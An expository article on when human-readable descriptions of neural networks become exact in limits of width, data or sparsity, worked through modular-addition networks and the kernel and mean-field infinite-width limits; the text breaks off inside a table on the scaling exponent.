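# When human-readable descriptions of neural networks hold: the limits of large width, many samples, and sparse or strong features

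## What it means to recover a description in a limit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets through many small corrections on example data. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained network computes its output from its input. Some explanations name properties of the input that the network represents, others trace a path through a few components, and a small number state a complete algorithm. Almost all are approximate because they leave out most of the weights, and the network's actual output differs from what they predict.

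In several known cases, the departure from a description shrinks as some quantity grows, such as the size of the network or the amount of training data. Physics has many such descriptions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which is derived by assuming infinitely many particles but still fits real, finite volumes of gas. It is an open question whether human-readable descriptions of networks work the same way, and the answer may differ between descriptions.

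### Networks, features and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which computes one number from several others. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and a deep network passes its input through several layers in turn. The simplest useful case is the two-layer network, which has two sets of weights and computes

$$f_N(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. Neuron i multiplies these numbers by its incoming weights w_i, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to get its activation. A common choice of σ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output weight a_i sets how much the activation contributes to the output, and the width N is the number of neurons in the hidden layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many layers of roughly this kind,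 alternating with attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

A layer's activations form a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and most researchers look for features in this space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition. The feature's activation should predict the presence of some concept, and changing that activation should change the behaviour connected with the concept. In the direction model, the activation vector h(x) is approximately a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength on the input x. Barez and colleagues regard this model as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

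A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing more than d features by using directions that overlap. This overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features add when one feature is read. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can mix concepts even when there are no more features than neurons.

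A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that researchers train to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the standard version, training minimizes the average over many inputs of

$$\lVert h-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where D is the dictionary and z lists how strongly each entry contributes. The squared term penalizes whatever part of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce (the reconstruction error). The other term pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label the dictionary entries by inspecting the inputs that activate them most.

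A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections to which researchers attribute one behaviour. For example, if a text contains A B C and later reaches A B again, two attention heads are enough to predict C in a small transformer with two layers of such heads. One head writes information about each token, or unit of text, into the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. The other head, at the latest B, finds that position and copies its token, C.

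### A definition, and the example of averaging

Write f for the output of the full computation, meaning everything the trained network does to an input with every weight and activation kept. Write g for the output of a simpler account. Choose a measure of mismatch d and a quantity N that can grow. Then g is a limiting description of f if

$$d(f_N,g)\to 0 \quad\text{as}\quad N\to\infty,$$

that is, if for any tolerance, however small, the mismatch stays below it once N is large enough.

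The definition would be empty without two conditions. First, g must be simpler than f, or the network would count as a description of itself. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties interpretability to a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and compares it to description length. By that standard, a g that nobody can use does not qualify, however accurate it is. Second, the mismatch must be small relative to the quantity being explained. Simon and colleagues note that the output of an untrained network with the 1/N factor above vanishes at infinite width. The description "the output is zero" then has almost no mismatch but explains nothing. A common remedy is to divide the mean squared mismatch by the variance of the quantity g is meant to reproduce.

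The simplest example of a limiting description is an average of independent draws. For most sequences of N rolls of a fair die, the statement "the average is 3.5" is false. But its typical error is about 1.71/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many rolls. The typical error is about 0.17 after 100 rolls and 0.017 after 10,000.

The two-layer network is an average too. If each neuron's weights were drawn independently from the same probability distribution, then for a fixed input x the terms a_iσ(w_i·x) would also be independent draws. The output would approach the expected value g(x) = E[aσ(w·x)] as N grows, with a typical error of s(x)/√N, where s(x) is the standard deviation of one term. Since g depends only on the distribution of neurons, its description can be far shorter than the list of weights. Random initial weights are independent, but training updates each neuron using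 an error that depends on all of them. Showing that trained neurons still average out this way, and at the 1/√N rate, therefore requires a separate argument.

### Average outputs, all outputs, internal steps

A claim that a description matches a network can mean that their outputs agree on average, that their outputs agree on every input, or that their internal steps agree. Evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

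Agreement on average means that the expected value of (f(x) − g(x))² goes to zero when x is drawn from a stated distribution, usually the test data. Most measures in use are of this type. To calculate loss recovery, for instance, researchers delete a set of activations and measure how much the network's performance drops. Loss recovery is the fraction of that drop that disappears when they replace the activations with a reconstruction instead of deleting them. A value near 1 suggests that the reconstruction works well on typical test inputs.

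Agreement on every input, meaning that the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| goes to zero, is a much stronger claim than agreement on average. Suppose f_N equals g except on a fraction 1/N of inputs, where it is off by 1. The mean squared mismatch is 1/N, which vanishes as N grows, but the worst mismatch stays at 1. The average also excludes inputs that the distribution never produces. Simon and colleagues describe a theory of deep learning that favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls for the opposite emphasis for the sake of AI safety, and proposes to build on renormalisation, a framework from physics for relating the fine detail of a system to its large-scale behaviour. Average-case agreement is a sensible target for predicting test performance, but a poor one for establishing that a network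 never does a particular thing.

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still compute it by different steps. For example, there are at least two ways to compute the absolute value of a number x. An "adding" network adds the positive part of x to the positive part of −x. A "subtracting" network doubles the positive part of x and subtracts x. When x is 3, both return 3. But if the unit that computes the positive part of x is forced to zero, the adding network returns 0 and the subtracting network returns −3. A description of one network's steps is therefore wrong for the other, and testing the outputs of the intact networks can't reveal the error.

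This is why faithfulness, meaning how closely a description reproduces a network's behaviour, has to cover what happens when someone changes parts of the network. Researchers often test circuits for two properties: a circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when all activations outside it are replaced with those from a different, corrupted input. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour.

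Interventions help, but they do not settle the matter alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several inferences that are often conflated. Researchers may be able to decode information from a layer even though no later computation uses it. An experiment may show that a component affects the output without showing which operation it performs. When researchers remove an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's contribution with the downstream response. Several circuit hypotheses can also fit the same input-output behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a case of underdetermination, in which incompatible theories fit all the available evidence.

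It is also hard to say which steps should agree. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of explanatory unit (neuron, feature, circuit, population) as a hypothesis. They cite a finding that individual features may differ between independently trained sparse autoencoders, while the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. Internal agreement can therefore hold at a coarse level and fail at a fine one. A description like g(x) = E[aσ(w·x)] can agree only at the coarse level, because no single neuron appears in it.

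### Whether interpretation needs idealization

Descriptions that become exact only at infinite size are not exact for any network anyone has trained, but one can defend them on the grounds that all interpretation relies on idealized models. Researchers who say they understand a mechanism understand a model with a few parts, and claim that the real network behaves enough like it. Nobody understands a list of several billion weights as such. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption, long used in signal processing, that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. The standard account of a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) describes a clean trigonometric algorithm, which the trained weights carry out only approximately. On this view, an infinitely wide network is another idealized model, with the advantage that researchers can sometimes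 derive its behaviour mathematically where an experimenter would have to guess. Simon and colleagues argue similarly that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world, and of little use.

The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the network as it is. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described the core of the field as taking a single model checkpoint, the saved weights from one moment in training, and understanding it, even if that takes a lot of time. This view is reasonable because people use particular networks with particular weights, and the parts an idealization leaves out still contribute to the computation. Researchers may also read the idealization into the network. According to Barez and colleagues, dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders can return interpretable features even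 where there is no superposition, so a readable dictionary is weak evidence that the network has the structure the method assumes. If a network does consist of readable units, this ought to be detectable in some property of the network itself.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a more modest position, taken from the philosophy of science, in which researchers use a sparse autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. This position is coherent, but it gives up the agreement between internal steps that many interpretability researchers want.

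The argument for idealization seems right that every usable explanation simplifies, but it does not establish that a given simplification is a good one for a given network. Testing that requires what Nanda demands, which is measuring the mismatch at the checkpoint's actual width and on the inputs that matter. The two sides are also closer than they sound, since Nanda's own work on modular arithmetic set out to understand one trained network and explained it with an idealized algorithm.

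### What can grow

Five quantities come up repeatedly as candidates for a limit.

| Quantity | What changes as it grows | Why the mismatch might shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Width | The network has more neurons per layer | Differences between individual neurons average out |
| Training samples | The network learns from more data | Accidents of the particular sample matter less |
| Sparsity | Fewer features are active on each input | Fewer active features interfere with one another |
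| Activation strength | The feature of interest is more strongly active | Its signal stands out from the interference |
| Dictionary size | The sparse autoencoder has more directions to choose from | The dictionary can reproduce more of each activation |

These limits differ in kind. Raising the width or the number of samples means training another network, so the result describes a family of networks and applies to any one of them only with an estimate of its error. Sparsity and strength can vary from input to input within a single network. Increasing the dictionary size enlarges the description without changing the network, so each gain in accuracy makes the description somewhat less readable. Specifying which quantity changes does not always determine the limit. *generalization and infinite width* contrasts two ways of scaling a very wide network: in the standard limit it generalizes poorly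 to new data, and in the mean-field limit "as well as possible".

The claim that a description holds "only in a limit" is a hypothesis about one of these quantities, and it can be wrong in two ways. The description may already be accurate at small values, so the limit isn't needed. Or the error may fall for a while and then level off above zero. For example, if the error is c + b/√N, where N is the width and b and c are positive, it falls as the width grows but never drops below c, so results at small widths can wrongly suggest that it will reach zero.

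For width, Simon and colleagues call the general form of the hypothesis the Discretization Hypothesis. It states that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer approximates a continuous process on a grid. They acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it, and say that a general benefit of finite size that no other method can deliver would refute it. They also warn that limits in two quantities need not commute, so a description that passes the test for width with a fixed training set may fail when the training set grows in proportion to width.

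## Modular addition: a sum over neurons that becomes an integral

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by p, so 50 + 20 is 11 modulo 59. The task has only p² possible inputs, small networks learn it perfectly, and researchers know in advance what a correct method must achieve. It is also the clearest case of a limiting description for a trained network, because in one kind of transformer the sum over neurons approaches an integral with a known answer.

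### The clock and the pizza

A network for this task takes two numbers a and b, gives every possible answer c a score called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on the task with p = 113. The transformer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) after its attention heads, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

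Their account of the trained network became known as the clock algorithm. The network turns each number a into the point (cos ka, sin ka) on a circle. Here k = 2πm/p, and the whole number m, the frequency, is the number of times the points wind around the circle as a runs from 0 to p. The network then adds the two angles, using identities such as

$$\cos k(a+b)=\cos ka\,\cos kb-\sin ka\,\sin kb,$$

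and gives answer c the logit cos(k(a+b−c)).

This logit is largest when c is the correct sum, but a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 59, the second-highest logit is 99.4 percent of the highest. The network therefore adds up waves of several frequencies, which all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found five frequencies in their network, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in its logits.

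The account does not explain how the network multiplies. The identity needs products such as cos ka cos kb, but a ReLU neuron only adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero. Attention can do some of the multiplying, but the MLP has to do the rest. Nanda and colleagues showed that certain weighted sums of the MLP's activations closely follow cos k(a+b) and sin k(a+b), with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained. These fits to recorded activations establish what the MLP computes, but not how its neurons compute it.

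Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm in transformers with constant attention, which simply average the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

Its direction gives half the angle that the network needs, so the MLP has to double it. Its distance from the centre depends on a − b, and the logit inherits that factor:

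$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos k(a+b-c).$$

The name "pizza" refers to slices, because midpoints that belong to the same answer lie on one line through the centre. When Zhong, Liu and colleagues reduced a trained network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula 75 percent. The extra factor is also a weakness, because if the points for a and b lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is almost at the centre and every answer gets nearly the same logit. With p = 59, the factor can drop to 0.027. Some networks combine both algorithms, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) takes as a sign that the training data alone don't determine the mechanism.

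Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, as an example of how neurons could double an angle. For one trained network, they also listed the coefficients of the 44 neurons for one circle and confirmed numerically that the weighted sum closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2). But one could not predict from the pizza account that a sum with those 44 coefficients would be close to a cosine.

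### Explicit weights for squared activations

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, closed the gap for a simpler network, whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Neuron i has a frequency and two phases, α and β, which shift its waves along the number line. Its input weights are cos(ka+α) and cos(kb+β), and its output weight for answer c is cos(kc+α+β). Squaring the sum of the input waves creates the product 2 cos(ka+α) cos(kb+β), which contains the wave cos(k(a+b)+α+β). Multiplying this by the output weight gives

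$$\tfrac12\cos k(a+b-c)+\text{a term that still contains }\alpha\text{ and }\beta.$$

The first term contains no phase, so it adds up across neurons. All the other terms keep some combination of α and β, and if the phases are random, they largely cancel. At the correct answer, the first term sums to N/2 over N neurons and the others sum to about √N, so the relative error is about 2/√N, or 9 percent for 512 neurons. The dependence on a − b also cancels, because a and b have separate phases.

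Gromov found that the test accuracy of these hand-set weights rises with width. In trained networks, α + β minus the output phase clustered tightly around zero, as the formula requires. The trained phases also cancelled the unwanted terms better than random ones did. The same weights work with ReLU, but the network must be wider to reach 100 percent accuracy.

Networks with squared activations do not need the infinite-width limit. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with at least 4(p−1) neurons, which is 232 for p = 59. Any such network that maximizes the margin (roughly, the lead of the correct logit over the highest wrong one) consists of single-frequency cosines whose input phases add up to the output phase. This solution is exact at finite width because squaring a sum of waves creates only a handful of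 new waves, and a few well-chosen phases cancel the unwanted ones. ReLU creates infinitely many new waves, so with cosine weights some error remains at any finite width.

It's also unclear how universal the cosines are in ReLU networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks trained with p = 97 have input weights closer to square waves, and that hand-built ReLU networks are more accurate with square input waves than with cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the existence of a solution doesn't explain why training finds it. Mean-field theories, covered in a later section, derive the same Fourier solution from the training process.

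### One rectangle per neuron

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the ReLU case in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained transformers of the pizza type, with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 neurons. They examined one network in detail, which used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and then checked 150 others trained from different random seeds.

They first observed that each neuron has one main frequency. For most neurons, a single frequency explained more than 96 percent of the variance in the neuron's input and more than 98 percent of the variance in its output weights, and the two frequencies almost always matched. The neurons therefore fall into four groups by frequency, which can be analysed separately. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the single frequency to a competition during training. Each neuron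 starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the one with the largest initial size and the best-aligned phases outgrows the rest.

The other observation, by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, is that the phase ψ of a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase φ of its input wave. The fit has an R² above 0.99 at frequency 12 in the main network (1 would be a perfect fit). He, Wang and colleagues found the same doubling in a ReLU network with p = 23.

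Put together, these observations give a formula for the MLP. Leaving aside the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which is the same for all neurons in a group, the group's contribution to the logit of c is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big[\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi_i\Big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\varphi_i),$$

where w_i is the overall strength of neuron i. If the phases cover the circle and the strengths match the gaps between them, this is a quadrature, meaning an approximation of the area under a curve by rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its position is the neuron's phase, its width is w_i, and its height is the rest of the term. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches

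$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big[\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos k(a+b-c).$$

The right-hand side is the clock's logit up to a constant, and multiplying it by the omitted factor gives the pizza's logit. The integral adds a step missing from the earlier accounts by deriving the doubled angle from ReLU and the pattern of phases instead of fitting it to the output.

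### How many neurons the integral needs

One can work out how quickly the sum approaches the integral by writing ReLU(cos θ) as a sum of waves:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac{\cos\theta}{2}+\frac2\pi\Big(\frac{\cos2\theta}{3}-\frac{\cos4\theta}{15}+\frac{\cos6\theta}{35}-\dots\Big).$$

In the integral, the output weight cos(kc+2φ) removes every term except the cos 2θ term. That term has coefficient 2/(3π), and integrating around the circle multiplies it by π, which gives the 2/3.

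Now suppose that a group has n neurons of equal strength with equally spaced phases. At n points, some fast waves take the same values as slow ones, much as a wheel on film can appear to turn backwards. The sum therefore lets through a few false terms along with the true one. For even n, the largest comes from the wave cos((n−2)θ). Its size relative to the true term is 3/((n−2)²−1), which is close to 3/n² when n is large. (An odd number of neurons above 3 does as well as twice that number.)

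With four neurons, the false term, cos(k(a+b+c)), is as large as the true one. If a + b is 10, such a group gives the answers 10 and 49 the same score, because 49 is −10 modulo 59. With eight neurons, the largest false term is less than 9 percent of the true one. Zhong and colleagues' example for doubling an angle is this eight-neuron rule in another form. It uses four absolute values, each computed by two ReLU neurons with opposite phases.

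Random phases are much less efficient. For a uniformly random phase, one neuron's contribution at the correct answer has mean 1/(3π) and mean square 1/8, so its standard deviation is about 3.2 times its mean. The sum over n neurons therefore has a typical relative error of about 3.2/√n.

| Neurons in the group | Largest false term, equally spaced phases | Typical error, random phases |
|---|---|---|
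| 4 | 100% | 159% |
| 8 | 3/35 = 8.6% | 112% |
| 16 | 3/195 = 1.5% | 79% |
| 32 | 3/899 = 0.33% | 56% |

Close to a million neurons with random phases would be needed to match 32 with equal spacing.

Trained networks fall between equal spacing and random phases. At frequency 12 in the main network, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and a standard deviation of 0.049. Equal spacing would give a standard deviation of zero, and independent random phases would give one about equal to the mean, so by this measure the trained phases look almost random. But Yip and colleagues ran all the inputs and found an error of 5 percent at this frequency and 3 to 5 percent across all four, whereas 116 random phases of equal strength would leave an error of around 30 percent.

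The wave expansion suggests why. More than 99 percent of the variance of the random-phase error comes from the averages over neurons of waves in φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ. If training brings these averages to zero, irregular gaps between neighbouring phases add little error. He and colleagues measured these four averages within a frequency group of their network and found all of them close to zero. Their network had a different p, so this is only suggestive evidence about the network that Yip and colleagues studied, where unequal neuron strengths may also help.

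### A proof as a test of the explanation

An interpretation can fit the data well without reflecting much understanding. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test: using the interpretation to prove a guarantee about the network with less computation than running it on every input. They tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers, across 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small, unstructured errors that compounded through the proof.

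Yip and colleagues point out that, by this test, the earlier accounts of the MLP contain no understanding of its inner working, because the only way to check them is to run the MLP on all inputs. With p = 59, that means 3,481 pairs and about 1.8 million neuron activations. The integral allows a shorter check. The rectangles approximate the area under a curve whose slope never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. The error within each rectangle is therefore at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase, integrated across the rectangle's width. Summing this over the neurons, with an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, bounds the error for every input at once. The computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons plus p, which is less than the number of weights in the layer.

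The resulting bounds on the relative error are 70, 49, 54 and 48 percent for the four frequencies. Because they are below 100 percent, they show that the integral explains at least something. But they are roughly 11 to 16 times the true errors, because the proof assumes the worst slope everywhere and ignores cancellation between errors in different places. Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to compute those cancellations efficiently. The ratio of bound to error would grow in wider networks, since with equally spaced phases a slope bound of this kind falls as 1/n, while the true error falls as 1/n².

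The guarantee also covers less than the whole MLP. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the percentages above concern only the absolute-value half, since the other half integrates to zero. When Yip and colleagues bounded the error for the full ReLU, the bound was better than guessing zero for the integral at three of the four frequencies and worse at frequency 12. They left a bound on the complete logits, including biases and the paths that bypass the MLP, for future work. The proof thus shows that the integral approximation is informative, but the evidence that it is accurate to within a few percent still comes from running all the inputs.

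The pattern is common across the other seeds but not universal. Of the 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In 78 of those 100, the doubled phase held at every frequency with an R² above 0.9, so about half of all the networks passed both checks. Across the same 100 networks, the true integration error was below 10 percent for 295 of the 358 network-frequency pairs.

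### Where the pizza account fails

The integral, together with the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, predicts that the network's logits follow the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues found that the pizza formula fit the complete logits with an R² of 0.86, while the clock formula reached 0.98, even though the network was supposed to use the pizza algorithm. For the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value term of ReLU, R² was 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock formula.

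The discrepancy comes from a smaller wave that the account had left out. Most neurons also respond weakly to a secondary frequency, which is almost always twice the main one, with a phase of about 2φ + π. Since the x/2 half of ReLU is linear, the contribution of this wave passes straight through it and adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos k(a-b)\,\cos k(a+b-c).$$

If the points for a and b lie opposite each other, cos(k(a−b)/2) is zero and the main term vanishes. But cos(k(a−b)) is then −1, so the secondary term favours the correct answer exactly where the pizza fails. When a and b are equal, the main term is at its strongest and the secondary term works against it. The two together make the logits depend less on a − b, which is why the clock formula fits better. (The main text of the paper derives the secondary term as if the small wave went through ReLU alone, which it does not. The argument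 through the linear half, which an appendix gives, avoids that problem.)

Zhong and colleagues had already found this secondary wave among the circles of their network and called it an accompanying pizza. They judged that it played no significant role in the final predictions, because accuracy stayed at 99.7 percent without it. That holds for accuracy, but leaving out the wave causes a substantial error in the logits.

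Adding more neurons would not fix this error. It would bring the sum closer to the integral of whatever function the neurons compute, so a description that omits part of that function would still be wrong. The limit removes only the error from having finitely many rectangles. Finding the right function to integrate is a separate problem, which Yip and colleagues solved by noticing that the logits did not fit the incomplete description.

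### Conditions for using the same method elsewhere

Yip and colleagues call their approach the infinite-width lens, and state three conditions for it to work.

1. The neurons in a group line up along a single variable, at least locally. In modular addition that variable is the phase.
2. The strength of each neuron is roughly proportional to the spacing of its neighbours along that variable.
3. Neighbouring neurons respond almost alike, on every input.

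Even the modular addition network meets the second condition only roughly. When Yip and colleagues centred each rectangle on its neuron's phase, the rectangles overlapped in some places and were too sparse in others.

It is unknown how often a language model's MLP meets these conditions, since Yip and colleagues applied the lens only to modular addition and describe the work as highly labour-intensive. The conditions seem plausible where many neurons handle one quantity that varies smoothly, such as an angle, a date or a position in a text. They seem implausible for unrelated facts, because a neuron that helps recall the capital of one country has no obvious neighbour that responds almost identically to every text.

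The first condition is probably the most restrictive, because the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If ten neurons cover one variable at a given spacing, covering two takes 100 and covering five takes 100,000, and a language model's layer has many other things to compute. For neurons that differ in many ways, averaging over a probability distribution is a more promising limit than a quadrature. The neurons don't have to be ordered, and if they are drawn independently, the error falls as 1/√N regardless of the number of variables.

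## Two infinite-width limits, and which one learns features

If training leaves the neurons close to independent draws from one distribution, a wide network's output is close to an average over that distribution. Whether the distribution reflects the task depends on how one rescales the network's output and its learning rate (the size of each training correction) as the width grows, because different choices lead to different infinitely wide networks. In the kernel limit, the hidden neurons stay as they were before training, while in the mean-field limit, training rearranges them to fit the task. Of the two, only the mean-field limit can therefore explain where learned features come from.

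### Dividing by √N: the kernel limit

Take the two-layer network from the first section, but divide the sum over neurons by √N instead of N:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Suppose the initial weights are drawn independently with mean zero and a typical size of 1. The N terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is about √N in size and the output is of order 1. As N grows, the outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. This limit is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), and it describes networks before training. The essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* traces it to a 1994 paper by Radford Neal.

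Gradient descent then moves every weight in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training examples. If a neuron's weights move by δ, its contribution to the output changes by about δ/√N. All N neurons move in directions that reduce the loss, so their changes add up to about √N·δ. To change the output by a fixed amount, each weight only has to move by about 1/√N. In a network with 10,000 neurons that is about 0.01, compared with initial weights of about 1.

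Because the incoming weights barely move, each neuron's activation on a given input barely changes either. The network also becomes linear in its weight changes. The quadratic terms that a linear approximation leaves out are about δ²/√N per neuron, or √N·δ² in total, and with δ = 1/√N this is 1/√N, which vanishes. A very wide network therefore behaves like

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\sum_k \frac{\partial f_0(x)}{\partial\theta_k}\,(\theta_k-\theta_{k,0}),$$

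where θ lists all the weights and the subscript 0 marks their values before training. This is linear regression. The derivatives act as the input variables, one for each weight, and the random initialization fixes them before training starts.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the resulting equation for the output during training. For squared error and learning rate η it is

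$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_j K(x,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big),$$

where y_j is the correct answer, or label, for training input x_j. The function K is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a correction made for one input changes the output on another, and for the two-layer network it is an average over neurons:

$$K(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x')+a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x')\,(x\cdot x')\Big].$$

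The neurons in this average are independent draws and stay almost where they started, so K approaches a fixed function. With ReLU neurons and standard Gaussian weights, it depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle θ between them:

$$K(x,x')=\frac{|x||x'|}{2\pi}\big[\sin\theta+2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big].$$

(Bayesian learning, which reweights random networks by how well they fit the data, leads to the same kind of regression, but its kernel contains only the σσ term.)

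The kernel limit is a limiting description in the full sense of the first section. It is unusually complete, because the trained network's predictions can be calculated without training it. But the formula for K does not include the labels, so the limiting network's measure of similarity between two inputs is the same whatever task it is learning.

### Dividing by N: the mean-field limit

Now divide the sum by N. If all the weights move by δ, the output changes by about N·δ/N, which is just δ. A fixed change in the output therefore requires a fixed change in the weights, however wide the network is. (The learning rate has to grow in proportion to N to make this possible, because the effect of each weight on the output shrinks as 1/N.)

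Since the neurons move, a description of the trained network has to track their distribution, ρ(a, w). The output f_ρ(x) is again the expected value of aσ(w·x), now taken under ρ. With squared error, each neuron moves downhill on the potential

$$\Psi(a,w;\rho)=\mathbb E_x\big[(f_\rho(x)-y(x))\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big]+\tfrac r2\big(a^2+|w|^2\big).$$

The first term is low for neurons that offset the network's remaining error, and the second penalizes large weights with strength r. Each neuron has a negligible effect on f_ρ and responds to the other neurons only through f_ρ. Physicists call such a system mean-field because each particle responds to the average effect of the others.

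If every training step also includes random noise of strength λ, the distribution eventually settles. Huang and Deng show that it then satisfies

$$\rho^*(a,w)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big[-\Psi(a,w;\rho^*)/\lambda\big].$$

This is a self-consistency equation because ρ* appears on both sides. The neurons determine the remaining error, which in turn determines the distribution of the neurons. Huang and Deng point out that the noise here is added explicitly. The noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, instead comes from estimating each step from a small random batch of examples.

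One can solve the equation by hand for a toy problem. Suppose the network has a single input, x = 1, with target output 1, and its neurons are linear, so that the output is the average of the products a_iw_i. If r and λ are 1 and Δ is the remaining error, the equation makes a and w jointly Gaussian with correlation Δ and average product Δ/(1−Δ²). Assuming Δ = 0.3 gives an average product of 0.33 and therefore an error of 0.67, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming Δ = 0.6 gives an error of 0.06, which is also inconsistent. The assumed and resulting errors match only at Δ = 0.445, where the output is 0.555.

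This network has learned a correlation between a and w, which is zero before training and 0.445 afterwards at any large width. If the output were divided by √N instead, an average product of 0.555/√N would give the same output. That average is about 0.006 for 10,000 neurons and goes to zero as N grows.

For neurons with a nonlinearity, integrating over a gives the distribution of the incoming weights alone:

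$$\rho^*(w)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big[-\frac{r|w|^2}{2\lambda}+\frac{c(w)^2}{2r\lambda}\Big],\qquad c(w)=\mathbb E_x\big[(y(x)-f_{\rho^*}(x))\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big].$$

Without data, the neurons' weights would form a round Gaussian cloud. Training adds neurons wherever their activation correlates strongly, positively or negatively, with the remaining error. Theorists call this feature learning because the hidden layer changes with the labels, but it doesn't guarantee features that a person can name.

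### The exponent γ, and deep networks

The two limits are points on a scale set by γ, where the output is divided by N to the power (1+γ)/2. Setting γ = 0 gives √N, and γ = 1 gives N. By the same calculation as before, each weight has to move by about N to the power (γ−1)/2.

| γ | Divide the sum by | Movement of each weight | With 10,000 neurons | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √N | 1/√N | 0.01 | Kernel |
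| 1/2 | N^(3/4) | 1/N^(1/4) | 0.1 | Kernel |
| 1 | N | fixed | about 1 | Mean-field |

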